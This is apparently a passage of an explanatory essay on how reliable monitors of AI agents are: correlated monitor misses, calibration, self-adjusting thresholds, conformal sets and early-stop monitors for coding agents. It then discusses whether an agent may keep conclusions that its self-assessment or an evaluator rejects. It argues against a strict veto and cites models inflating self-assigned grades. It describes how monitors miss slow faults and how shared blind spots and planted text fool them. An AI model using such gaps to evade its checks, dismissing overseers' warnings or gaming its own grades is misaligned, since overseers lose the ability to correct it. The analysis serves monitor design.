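An agent's developers may also add a second language model to catch what the first monitor misses. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. But their misses may not be independent, because models are often trained in similar ways on much of the same text, and two monitors may read the same misleading log. An attacker's message that fools one could well fool the other. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might also share the mistake that led the agent to act.

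If half of each monitor's misses came from a shared blind spot, about 5% of dangerous actions would get past both monitors, five times the rate for independent monitors. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot could not bring the rate below 5%. A different kind of check might, such as a fixed rule that blocks certain commands or a test of what the action actually changed.

Developers can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same set of known dangerous actions and counting how many both miss. With 200 such actions and the rates above, independent monitors would both miss about 2, while monitors with the shared blind spot would both miss about 10. Testing each monitor separately would give a 10% miss rate in either case.

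## Working with a monitor whose error rates are wrong

The plant agent has so far relied on its alarm's stated error rates. If the true false-alarm rate is 20% instead of 5%, the chance of a leak after an alarm is only 4.6%. An agent that cannot inspect should then keep the plant running, which costs 4.6 on average, whereas shutting down costs 10. Over 10,000 shifts, shutting down after every alarm would cost 21,250 in total, more than twice the total with no alarm. Shutting down is the better choice only when the false-alarm rate is below about 8.6%, the break-even rate calculated earlier.

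Wrong error rates would do much less harm to an agent that can inspect. It would order 2,075 inspections instead of 590, raising its total cost from 2,040 to 3,525, but inspecting would still be its lowest-cost response to an alarm.

### Noticing the error

The first clue is the number of alarms, which would be about 21 in 100 shifts when the agent expects about 6. The agent can't tell the cause from the count alone, because there would be just as many alarms if the alarm worked as stated but 17.5% of shifts had leaks. In that case, each alarm would mean an 80% chance of a leak. The agent could usually tell which explanation is right by checking a few alarms. If 80% of alarms were real, three in a row would all be false less than 1% of the time.

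A *reliability diagram* is the standard check for a monitor that outputs probabilities. An analyst sorts past outputs into groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of each group's cases that had a leak against the group's average output. The points for a calibrated monitor lie on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

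A small calibration error may harm an agent's decisions more than a large one. Suppose a shutdown costs 10 and running with a fault costs 100, so the agent shuts down when the monitor's output is above 10%. Half of the outputs are 12% when the true probability of a fault is 8%, and the other half are 30% when it is 60%. The average calibration error is 17 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the second half. That larger error doesn't change the agent's decision, because it would shut down at either 30% or 60%. The smaller error does, because the agent shuts down at a cost of 10 when running would have an expected cost of 8.

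Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that calibration error can also jump when a monitor's outputs barely change. A monitor that always outputs 50% for an event that happens half the time has a calibration error of zero. If it instead output 50.1% whenever the event was about to happen and 49.9% whenever it was not, its error, calculated without grouping similar outputs, would be about 50 percentage points.

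An alternative is to measure how much an agent loses by acting on miscalibrated predictions. *Swap regret* is the most an agent could have gained by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. With the 20% false-alarm rate, replacing every shutdown with continued running would save 11,250 over 10,000 shifts. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that swap regret equals the gain from recalibrating the predictor.

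A monitor may serve many users with different stakes, so researchers look at the largest swap regret over all decisions with bounded stakes. Nobody can estimate this maximum reliably from records. If every past output was slightly different, someone choosing in hindsight can pick the perfect action for each one, and even a perfectly calibrated monitor seems to cause large regret. Bairaktari and colleagues solve this by having the agent round the outputs before acting, so that each rounded value covers many cases. They prove that their new measure then limits the regret for every decision and that a modest sample is enough to estimate it.

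### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these checks compare the monitor's outputs with what happened, but acting on an alarm can hide what would have happened otherwise. If the agent shuts the plant down and restarts it without looking for a leak, it records a cost of 10 and no damage, whether or not the alarm was real. An agent that always responds this way will find out about leaks the monitor missed, because they damage the plant, but it won't find out which alarms were false.

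The records may even be misleading. Since the agent's shutdowns prevent the damage, no damage ever follows an alarm. Someone who recalibrated the alarm against recorded damage would conclude that an alarm means no danger. The agent would then stop shutting down, and the damage would return.

Medicine has the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the patients die even sooner, which increases the area under the model's ROC curve.

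They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for the doctors' decisions. The proof covers a simple setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. A useful warning system should often look less accurate once people act on it.

Random audits solve part of the problem. The plant agent could pick one alarm in ten at random and inspect before shutting down. If none of 20 audits found a leak, the result would favour the 20% false-alarm rate over the stated 5% by a likelihood ratio of about 13. The choice must be random because an agent that audited only the alarms it doubted would find too few real leaks. The agent also can't learn about leaks in shifts without an alarm by auditing alarms, and if it shuts down after an inspection, it still doesn't learn how much damage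 the leak would have done. To learn about that damage, it would have to leave the plant running. If the stated error rates were right, the expected loss from doing so after an alarm would be about 6 higher than from shutting down.

### Drift, and alarms that adjust themselves

Developers can watch a monitor's inputs without waiting for outcomes. A *drift detector* compares recent data with a reference sample and raises an alarm when they differ, but it can be wrong too. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods and found that one common measure, the population stability index, often raised false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 samples. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a detector for changes in calibration that limits false alarms, but it reacts to improvements as well as deterioration, so someone has to check afterwards whether calibration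 got better or worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests for changes that make a model perform much worse than it did on its calibration data.

Some monitors avoid a rising false-alarm rate by adjusting their own thresholds. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses a common design. After each alarm the threshold rises by η × (1 − α), and after each quiet reading it falls by η × α, where α is the target alarm rate and η is the step size. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate must equal α, whatever is happening in the plant.

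Suppose α is 5% and η is 0.1 units of gas. A leak that permanently raises the readings by 2 units causes about 2 / 0.1 = 20 extra alarms. By then the threshold has also risen by 2 units, and the alarm rate returns to 5% even though the leak continues. A leak that grows by 0.001 units per reading raises the alarm rate by 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, from 5% to 6%, no matter how large the leak becomes.

Atarmla also proves a limit on every possible monitor. If a monitor must tolerate harmless drift up to a certain speed, it can detect a fault that grows at up to twice that speed no more often than it raises false alarms. A sensor may be drifting down at the tolerated speed while a leak pushes its readings up twice as fast, and the readings then look exactly like harmless upward drift.

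Changes too slow for the usual tests to find can sometimes still be detected, because a self-adjusting monitor's alarm count varies much less than a count of independent alarms would. In one simulation with windows of 3,200 readings, the standard formula overstated the variation about fivefold. When the test uses the correct variation, halving a fault's speed doubles the observation time needed to notice it, instead of quadrupling it.

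### Recalibrating the monitor

Once someone has found the error, they can try to correct the outputs. The usual method for neural networks is *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a number τ, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for answer i, and the sum runs over all answers. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. Developers choose the temperature that makes the recorded outcomes most probable.

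When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. Suppose a monitor is right only 75% of the time when it outputs 90%. Its odds should be 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and since 3 is the square root of 9, the right temperature is 2. If the developers then moved the monitor to a plant where its 90% was correct, the same temperature would wrongly lower it to 75%.

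*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the method's main weakness for language models, which people use for many kinds of task. The paper suggests three causes: a single temperature may be too crude, the model itself stays fixed, and the temperature may fit peculiarities of the calibration data. Its alternative adjusts the model during training and rewards it for spreading its probabilities more evenly. In tests on four open models, this approach had its clearest advantage on kinds of question not used in that training. The reward assumes that the model is overconfident, as these four were, and could make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

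Temperature scaling also cannot correct a neglected base rate. An agent that treats the plant's alarm as a 95% chance of a leak should lower its estimate to 16%, but no temperature moves a probability from one side of 50% to the other. The agent should instead multiply the odds by a constant. For example, when the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, the alarm's likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 4.75, so the agent should divide the odds of a leak after an alarm by 4. The earlier experiments with a calibrated critic showed that an intervention can fail even when the probabilities are correct.

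### Choosing without knowing the rates

Sometimes the agent has to act before anyone has measured the error. Suppose it knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 2% and 20%, and that the base rate and hit rate are as stated. The expected costs after an alarm are:

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of a leak | Keep running | Shut down | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32.4% | 32.4 | 10 | 4.2 |
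| 5% | 16.1% | 16.1 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 8.8% | 8.8 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 4.6 | 10 | 1.5 |

Inspecting is the best choice at every error rate in the range, so an agent that can inspect does not need to know the exact rate. For an agent that cannot inspect, the best choice depends on the rate.

One rule for such cases is *minimax regret*. An act's regret is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the best act, given the true rate, and the agent chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 22.4 for keeping the plant running, if the rate is 2%, and 5.4 for shutting down, if the rate is 20%, so the agent should shut down. In this two-way choice, the rule is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the possible leak probabilities, here 18.5%, with the 10% threshold.

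But the result depends on whether the agent counts regret per alarm or per shift. A high false-alarm rate also means more alarms, and therefore more unnecessary shutdowns. Over 10,000 shifts, shutting down after every alarm could cost up to 11,250 more than the better policy, while ignoring every alarm could cost up to 6,570 more. Minimax regret over the whole period therefore favours ignoring the alarm.

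The other approach is to give each possible false-alarm rate a probability and use the weighted average. If every rate from 2% to 20% is equally likely, the average is 11%, and an alarm means an 8.0% chance of a leak, which is too low to justify a shutdown. An easy mistake is to calculate the chance of a leak for each rate and average the results, which gives 10.4% and favours a shutdown. An alarm is more likely to sound if the false-alarm rate is high, so the alarm is itself evidence of a high rate, and that calculation ignores this evidence.

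Only the average rate matters here, and the agent should shut down if that average is below 8.6%. An agent that assigned 80% probability to the stated rate of 5% and 20% probability to a rate of 20% would have an average of 8%, so it would shut down. Averaging gives consistent answers per alarm and per shift, but it requires a prior that someone can defend. Minimax regret requires only the lowest and highest possible rates, but it is very sensitive to them. Neither problem has to last long, because counting alarms would help the agent estimate the rate. A hundred shifts would produce about 3 alarms at the lowest rate and 21 at the highest.

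### When a forecast is reliable enough to act on

A guarantee about a monitor's calibration can also narrow the possibilities. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) looks for the rule with the best expected result in the worst case the guarantee allows. If the forecasts are fully calibrated, the rule is to act as if they were true. If there is no guarantee, the rule is to ignore them and pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad, so the plant agent would shut down every shift.

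The agent can provably treat the forecasts as true under a much weaker condition than full calibration, called *decision calibration*. The forecasts only have to be right on average across the cases that lead to each act. Suppose the monitor gives a 12% chance of a leak in half of the cases where the agent shuts down and 40% in the other half. The average is 26%, so the monitor meets the condition for shutdowns if 26% of these cases have leaks. An agent with two acts therefore has only two averages to check.

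The guarantee covers the worst case, so the agent could do better in other cases. The true figures behind those outputs could be 5% and 47%, which also average 26%. The agent would then do better to keep running when the output was 12%, but it could not know this from decision calibration alone.

When a monitor has some weaker form of calibration, the decision rule with the best worst-case result may depart from the monitor's forecasts. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues tested one such rule on two datasets. It did better than trusting the forecasts when conditions changed in a way that preserved the calibration guarantee, and only slightly worse when conditions stayed the same. They also cite work by Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona on minimax regret when a forecast can be off by a limited amount. In the plant, if the monitor's output is 5% but could be off by 20 points, the true probability is between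 0% and 25%. The midpoint, 12.5%, is above the shutdown threshold, so the minimax-regret rule is to shut down even though the monitor's output is below the threshold.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works with any model, however badly calibrated. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the common version:

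1. Collect past cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the model.
2. Score how badly the model did on each, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true outcome.
3. Find the cutoff. With 99 cases and a 95% target, it is the 95th smallest score.
4. For a new case, include every outcome whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

If the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. An ageing sensor breaks this assumption because later cases differ systematically from earlier ones.

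The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, which can make it worthless for rare events. In the plant, a set that contained only "no leak" in every shift would be right 99% of the time, exceeding the target while missing every leak. Developers can fix this by calibrating on leaks separately, but a 95% target then needs at least 19 recorded leaks, which would take about 1,900 shifts to collect. Hullman and colleagues add that people often misread the average guarantee as applying to a particular case, and that a set does not show which of its members is more likely.

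Prediction sets suit an agent that wants to limit its losses with high probability and cares less about the average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that well-designed sets give such an agent all the information it needs. It should choose the act with the lowest worst-case cost across the outcomes in the set. In the plant, if the set contains both "leak" and "no leak", the worst-case costs are 100 for running, 11 for inspecting and 10 for shutting down. The agent would shut down, even though inspecting after an ordinary alarm costs only 2.6 on average.

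*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead minimises the expected loss in the worst case the coverage guarantee allows, including the chance that the truth is outside the set. Suppose the set contains only "no leak", but there is a 5% chance that this is wrong. The expected loss would then be 5 for running the plant and 1.5 for inspecting, so the agent would inspect. If the agent considered only the outcomes in the set, it would keep the plant running.

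### Limiting false alarms over a long task

A monitor that checks an agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 20 independent checks, it would interrupt 64% of attempts that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) limits the false-alarm rate for the whole attempt. At each step, it estimates a likelihood ratio from all the monitor's scores so far, as in Wald's test. It uses the highest ratio that each past successful attempt reached to set a threshold that only a chosen share of successful attempts would ever cross, with a margin for the limited sample. With the paper's settings, a 5% cap requires at least 116 past successful attempts.

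Calibrated scores do not cap the false-alarm rate. Suppose every attempt at a set of tasks has a 30% chance of success, and the monitor correctly outputs 30% each time. An agent that stops whenever the chance of success is below 40% would stop every attempt that was going to succeed. On HotPotQA, with the false-alarm rate meant to stay at or below 40%, the uncorrected monitor's rate was 60%. The new method's rate was 31%, and it caught 78% of failing attempts.

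The savings varied. On one set of mathematics problems, stopping early used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, hardly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random. The best result kept 90% of the correct answers using 80% of the tokens. The method also assumes that future successful attempts will resemble the recorded ones.

### Learn then Bet

Sadhuka and colleagues start with an existing monitor, while Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, also learn the monitor, choosing rules that suit the test they will later apply. Each rule combines observable events, such as a failed action that the agent has tried before. The monitor fires at every step where at least one rule applies.

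A single firing proves little, so the method keeps a score that works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets at each step that the monitor will fire. The score is multiplied by

exp(λ) / (1 − p + p × exp(λ)) if the monitor fires, and 1 / (1 − p + p × exp(λ)) if it does not

where p is a reference rate of firing and λ is the size of the bet. If the monitor fires with probability p, these factors average exactly 1, so the bet is fair. If it fires less often, the gambler tends to lose. A gambler who starts with 1 and has no advantage has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, so the system intervenes when the score reaches 1/α.

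In the experiment, p was 0.78 and α was 1%. Each firing multiplied the score by about 1.07 and each quiet step by about 0.77, so one quiet step cancelled just over four firings. If the monitor fired at every step, the score passed 100 at step 73.

The basic guarantee allows for some unusual attempts. If the monitor's average chance of firing stays at or below p in all but a share ε of the attempts that need no intervention, the probability of a false intervention is at most α + ε. With the experiment's settings of 1% and 10%, this bound would be 11%.

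That figure depends on p being correct, but the method has to learn p and the rules from the same past attempts. The full guarantee therefore adds allowances for the limited data and rests on two assumptions. Future successes must be exchangeable with past successes, and future failures with past failures. The learned monitor must also be stable, meaning that swapping some training attempts for others would rarely change its behaviour much. The share of attempts that fail can change without breaking the guarantee, but a new type of task could break it.

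The allowances are large for small samples. With only 34 successful attempts in the training data, the paper's simplified formula cannot guarantee a false-intervention rate below about 36% with 95% confidence, even if the monitor is perfectly stable. The exact formula gives a tighter bound but is harder to calculate.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a small coding agent and 300 real software bugs, using 180 for learning and 120 for evaluation. Without the monitor, the agent fixed 22 of the 120. The monitor saved 34% of the tokens by stopping 32 attempts. It stopped 29 of the 98 attempts that would have failed, or 30%, and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false-intervention rate of 13.6%. With only 22 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

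The share of completed attempts that succeeded rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, although the number of bugs fixed fell from 22 to 19. Whether this is a gain depends on how the saved tokens are used. If the agent spent them on similar new bugs with the same results, it would fix about 29 bugs with the number of tokens it previously used to fix 22.

The monitor gave identical scores to a correct stop and a false one because it fired at all 73 steps of both attempts. In the correctly stopped attempt, the agent kept repeating an edit that could not work. In the falsely stopped one, the agent had already changed the setting involved in the bug and was searching the documentation.

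In this test 91% of stops were correct, largely because 82% of attempts failed. If only 10% of attempts had failed, the same error rates would have made about 19% of stops correct.

### Whether the intervention helps

None of these guarantees covers what happens after the agent acts. Chen and colleagues state that the effect of an intervention on the rest of the attempt depends on the application. Their test only stopped attempts, which can save tokens but cannot fix a bug. Suppose the system had instead handed the same 32 attempts to another model. If that model failed on all three attempts that would have succeeded, it would have had to succeed on at least four of the other 29 to increase the number of bugs fixed. The false-intervention rate would be the same however many of those 29 it fixed.

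*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) comes closer to what an agent needs because it gives a separate set of possible outcomes for each act. But records show only the outcome of the act the agent chose, so the other outcomes are again missing. A pilot of the kind described earlier can supply them if the system intervenes after only a random half of its alarms. The half left alone also shows how many alarms were false. A coding agent's developers can run such a pilot if they accept some failed attempts, but in the plant it would mean letting real leaks continue.

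## Warnings about the agent's own reasoning

A warning can also be about the agent's reasoning. Suppose a reviewing program reports that the plant agent's leak calculations are usually wrong, but does not identify a mistake in the latest one. The warning gives the agent a reason to distrust the 16% estimate it was about to act on, even though it is not evidence for or against a leak.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) examines a case of this kind. An AI agent checks a software library for security holes. It traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit the function. Before the agent files its report, an evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator has found no particular error, and this time the warning is wrong, but the agent has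 no way of knowing that.

The source code is *first-order evidence*, which bears directly on whether the function is safe, while the warning is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on whether the agent reasoned soundly about the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. This gives Aisha reason to question whether her readings support her answer, even though hypoxia doesn't change how far the fuel will take her. Someone on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to doubt the answer.

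In Agolli's example, the agent's *self-assessment*, the part that judges whether the agent's conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. This is *epistemic akrasia*, believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it. A designer could prevent it with a *veto*, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Perspectivism cannot settle whether the veto is a good rule, because philosophers disagree about what the agent's evidence supports after the warning.

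### Three views of a misleading warning

David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz have argued that a credible warning *defeats* the belief, so the source code no longer justifies the agent's conclusion. Christensen explains this with his principle of Independence, which requires people to set their reasoning aside when they judge a warning about it. Otherwise Aisha could argue that hypoxia cannot have affected her because her readings support her answer. If she sets her calculation aside, she has only the pilots' success rate to go on and should be about 50% confident.

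In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Michael Titelbaum starts from the premise that akrasia is always irrational and reaches the opposite verdict, that no testimony can make it rational to be mistaken about what rationality requires. He imagines a rule that people must believe whatever a reliable authority tells them. If an authority said that it is irrational to believe what authorities say, anyone who followed the rule would hold a belief they considered irrational. To avoid this, the rule needs an exception for claims that contradict the true requirements of rationality. Titelbaum argues that other rules about evidence need the same exception, because they could otherwise undermine one another.

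Titelbaum applies this to two people who are equally good at arithmetic but get different answers to the same problem. The one who calculated correctly should keep that answer. By the same reasoning, the security agent should keep its conclusion and reject the warning. This is little help to an agent that cannot tell whether it reasoned correctly, but Titelbaum is evaluating states of mind, not giving advice.

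Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that an agent can rationally accept a conclusion and doubt it at the same time, because the code can justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the doubt. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013), she considers a rule that people should give up a belief when they have strong evidence that their reasoning was flawed. They could also get evidence that they were misapplying this rule, and would then need another rule, and so on without end. The only way to stop is to accept some rule that no evidence can defeat. But then the agent's original rule of inference could be immune to defeat too. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that some theories of defeat escape this argument.

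Akrasia also seems reasonable in some cases. Suppose someone looks at a clock that has no numbers and whose minute hand moves in one-minute jumps. The hand is at 20 minutes past, and she should be most confident of 20 and a little less confident of 19 and 21. She knows that her confidence in 20 would be too high if the hand were really at 19 or 21, and that it could not be too low. She should therefore be more confident of 20 than she expects her evidence to support. *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) offers several families of counterexamples. Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) argues that akrasia is not irrational in itself, although typical akratic beliefs are irrational for other reasons.

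### The case for always obeying

A designer could adopt the veto without settling this dispute, and the best argument for doing so comes from Lasonen-Aarnio's *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*. In her example, a woman named Lobelia works through real forensic cases in a mountain hut and correctly identifies a culprit. A friend who is a doctor then tells her, wrongly, that she has hypoxia. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Lobelia can keep her belief and still know who did it, but that she deserves criticism if she does, because whatever leads her to keep it would also lead her to keep beliefs when such warnings were right.

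If warnings like the doctor's are right 90% of the time, a habit of suspending judgement does better than a habit of keeping the belief. Assuming that the badness of a false belief outweighs the goodness of a true one, suspending judgement is better whenever at least half of the beliefs in such situations would be false. A weaker warning might not justify suspending judgement. If Lobelia learned only that there had been a 10% chance of hypoxia, keeping her belief could be the better habit.

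Ignoring only the misleading warnings would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people cannot do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had already failed to notice. Similarly, climbers check their knots every time because they cannot arrange to check only when they have made a mistake.

Agolli accepts that obeying is the best policy for an agent with no way to tell good warnings from bad, but doubts that every AI agent is in this position. One part of a program may respond to signs of an error that another part cannot detect. Even an imperfect response to these signs may work better than obeying every warning.

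### A thousand warned conclusions

Agolli's calculation starts with 1,000 conclusions that an evaluator has warned about. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 conclusions come from unsound reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. For simplicity, Agolli assumes that sound reasoning always leads to true conclusions and unsound reasoning to false ones. Keeping a true conclusion scores 1, keeping a false one scores −1, and giving up either kind scores 0.

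Suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as a state that works like confidence, that is present for 95% of sound conclusions and 5% of unsound ones. The plant's alarm has the same error rates.

| Response to a warning | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |

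The signal is useful for the same reason that a strong enough alarm justifies a shutdown. The odds are 9 to 1 against a warned conclusion being sound, but the signal's likelihood ratio of 19 shifts them to about 2 to 1 in favor.

The self-assessment cannot use this signal, but it has some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the doubtful step in the reasoning. It approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. Agolli divides the 1,000 cases as follows:

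| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 unsound ones. But a veto matters only when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep. It does so in 101 cases, and it is wrong in 57 of them. Most of its correct judgments are rejections of the 836 unsound conclusions in the last row, which the agent gives up anyway. The signal is present in all 101 disputed cases, and it is usually present only when the reasoning was sound.

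With the veto, the agent would lose 57 sound conclusions and avoid 44 unsound ones, so its score would fall from 50 to 37. Before giving any reviewer the power to overrule an agent, a designer should therefore measure how often the reviewer is right when the two disagree, because the reviewer's overall accuracy can be very misleading.

### Checking the disputed conclusions

The self-assessment is still useful in the disputed cases. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves. Agolli therefore considers an agent that uses its conclusions in further work and later reports them to other investigators. Each sound report adds another 1 to the agent's score, and each unsound one subtracts 1. The agent can verify a conclusion before reporting it, which subtracts 0.2. Verification always shows whether the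 reasoning was sound, and the agent withholds the unsound reports.

Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions without verification would score 57 − 44 = 13. Verifying them first would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 approved conclusions, verification would cost more than it saved, because it would prevent only one bad report. The total scores, for using and reporting the conclusions together, are:

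| What the agent does with the conclusions it would keep | Total score |
|---|---|
| Obeys the self-assessment and drops the 101 | 74 |
| Ignores the self-assessment and reports all 140 unchecked | 100 |
| Verifies all 140 before reporting | 117 |
| Verifies only the 101 that the self-assessment rejects | 123.8 |

Verification accounts for most of the improvement over ignoring the self-assessment. The self-assessment adds the last 6.8 points by showing which conclusions the agent can safely report without checking. As with the plant's inspection, the information's value depends on whether it could change what the agent does.

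Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment is a reason to examine a conclusion, and perhaps to delay an irreversible action, but not automatically a reason to withdraw the conclusion. Continuing to use the disputed conclusions before verifying them is justified only if the harm from an unsound one is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a sound one (57 sound conclusions divided by 44 unsound ones). Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that false beliefs do more harm than true ones do good. If the harm were 1.5 times the good, using the 101 disputed conclusions would score 57 − 66 = −9. The agent should then stop relying on them, but verifying them before reporting would still gain 36.8.

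### Why agreement is a poor target

Developers might instead train an agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that a conflict between them does not show which is wrong. In another example, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. This conflict looks just like the security agent's, but here the agent should give up its conclusion.

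Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree could also teach it to approve every conclusion it keeps. That would remove the conflicts that show which conclusions to verify. Agolli cites studies in which similar methods made either the answers or the self-assessments worse. Huang and colleagues found that language models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting found that when models' own grades determined their rewards in training, the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

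Agolli recommends giving the self-assessment access to the signal while keeping the self-assessment's own checks. It could then take into account that 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions (56%) were sound. It would approve them as more likely sound than not, and could still mark them for verification.

### Whether language models have such a signal

Agolli's argument applies only to an agent with an internal signal that tracks whether its reasoning was sound and affects which conclusions it keeps after a credible warning. The agent's self-assessment must have no access to this signal or to any record of how well the agent's choices about which conclusions to keep have turned out. The signal must also carry information that the self-assessment doesn't already include.

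The studies that Agolli cites support parts of this. Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal states to detect its wrong answers. For one model on one set of questions, the classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.85, compared with 0.74 when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true. The model therefore contained information about its errors that its judgements did not fully reflect.

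A model may contain such information without using it. Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Contrary advice easily changed the answer until confidence reached a certain level, where the model abruptly became resistant. Later work by the same group found causal evidence that internal confidence affects whether models decline to answer.

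Models are more limited in what they can report about themselves. In 2025 Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and asked the models about them. The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Jiawei Wang and colleagues found that the confidence models express in words does not guide when they decline to answer. But models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, though only on simple tasks.

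Agolli says these findings do not show that any current system has the required arrangement. They concern whether answers are correct, which is not the same as whether the reasoning was sound, since sound reasoning can reach a false answer from misleading inputs and bad reasoning can reach a true one by luck. None of the studies showed that a signal of soundness guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while the model is unable to use that signal to assess itself.

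The example also assumes a signal as accurate as the plant's alarm, whose area was about 0.99. With the same kind of bell curves but an area of only 0.85, as for Orgad's classifier, the agent would do best to keep only the conclusions with the strongest signals. It would keep about 22 sound conclusions and 12 unsound ones, for a score of about 11 instead of 50. That still beats obeying every warning, but it leaves little room for error in the estimates.

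Agolli proposes experiments to look for the arrangement directly. Researchers could strengthen or weaken a candidate signal while keeping the warning the same, and see whether the agent changes which conclusions it keeps but not how it assesses them. They could then vary the evaluator's record and look for the opposite pattern. The test cases would need to include true conclusions from bad reasoning and false conclusions from good reasoning, to distinguish a signal that the reasoning is sound from a signal that the conclusion is correct.

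### Using a conclusion to dismiss the warning

An agent that is allowed to keep a belief despite a warning could use the belief to explain the warning away. Defending a method by citing its own disputed results is called *bootstrapping*. *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* retells Horowitz's best-known example, in which a police detective named Sam correctly works out that Lucy stole some jewels. A colleague points out that Sam is badly short of sleep, which has often led him to make mistakes. If Sam keeps his belief, he could reason that since Lucy did it and he concluded that she did, his reasoning must be working. After a series of such cases, he could credit himself with a superb record and dismiss every warning about his tiredness. Horowitz argues that this is absurd, and that any view on which akrasia is rational in these cases would allow it.

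In Agolli's example, an agent that counted every conclusion it kept as a success would score itself 140 out of 140, though only 95 of those conclusions were sound. If it kept all 1,000 conclusions, it would score itself 1,000 out of 1,000.

Agolli replies that the agent's track record has to come from comparing its conclusions with independently established facts. If the conclusions are about security holes, someone could try the attacks and see which ones work. The agent would then learn that about 68% of the conclusions it kept after a warning were sound, and it could use that figure without assuming that its latest conclusion is sound.

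A record of this kind helps only if whatever prompted the new warning has not also affected the signal. Hypoxia could impair both Aisha's arithmetic and her sense of whether she had got it right. Text that an attacker planted in the source code might lead the security agent to a false conclusion and make the agent more confident in it.

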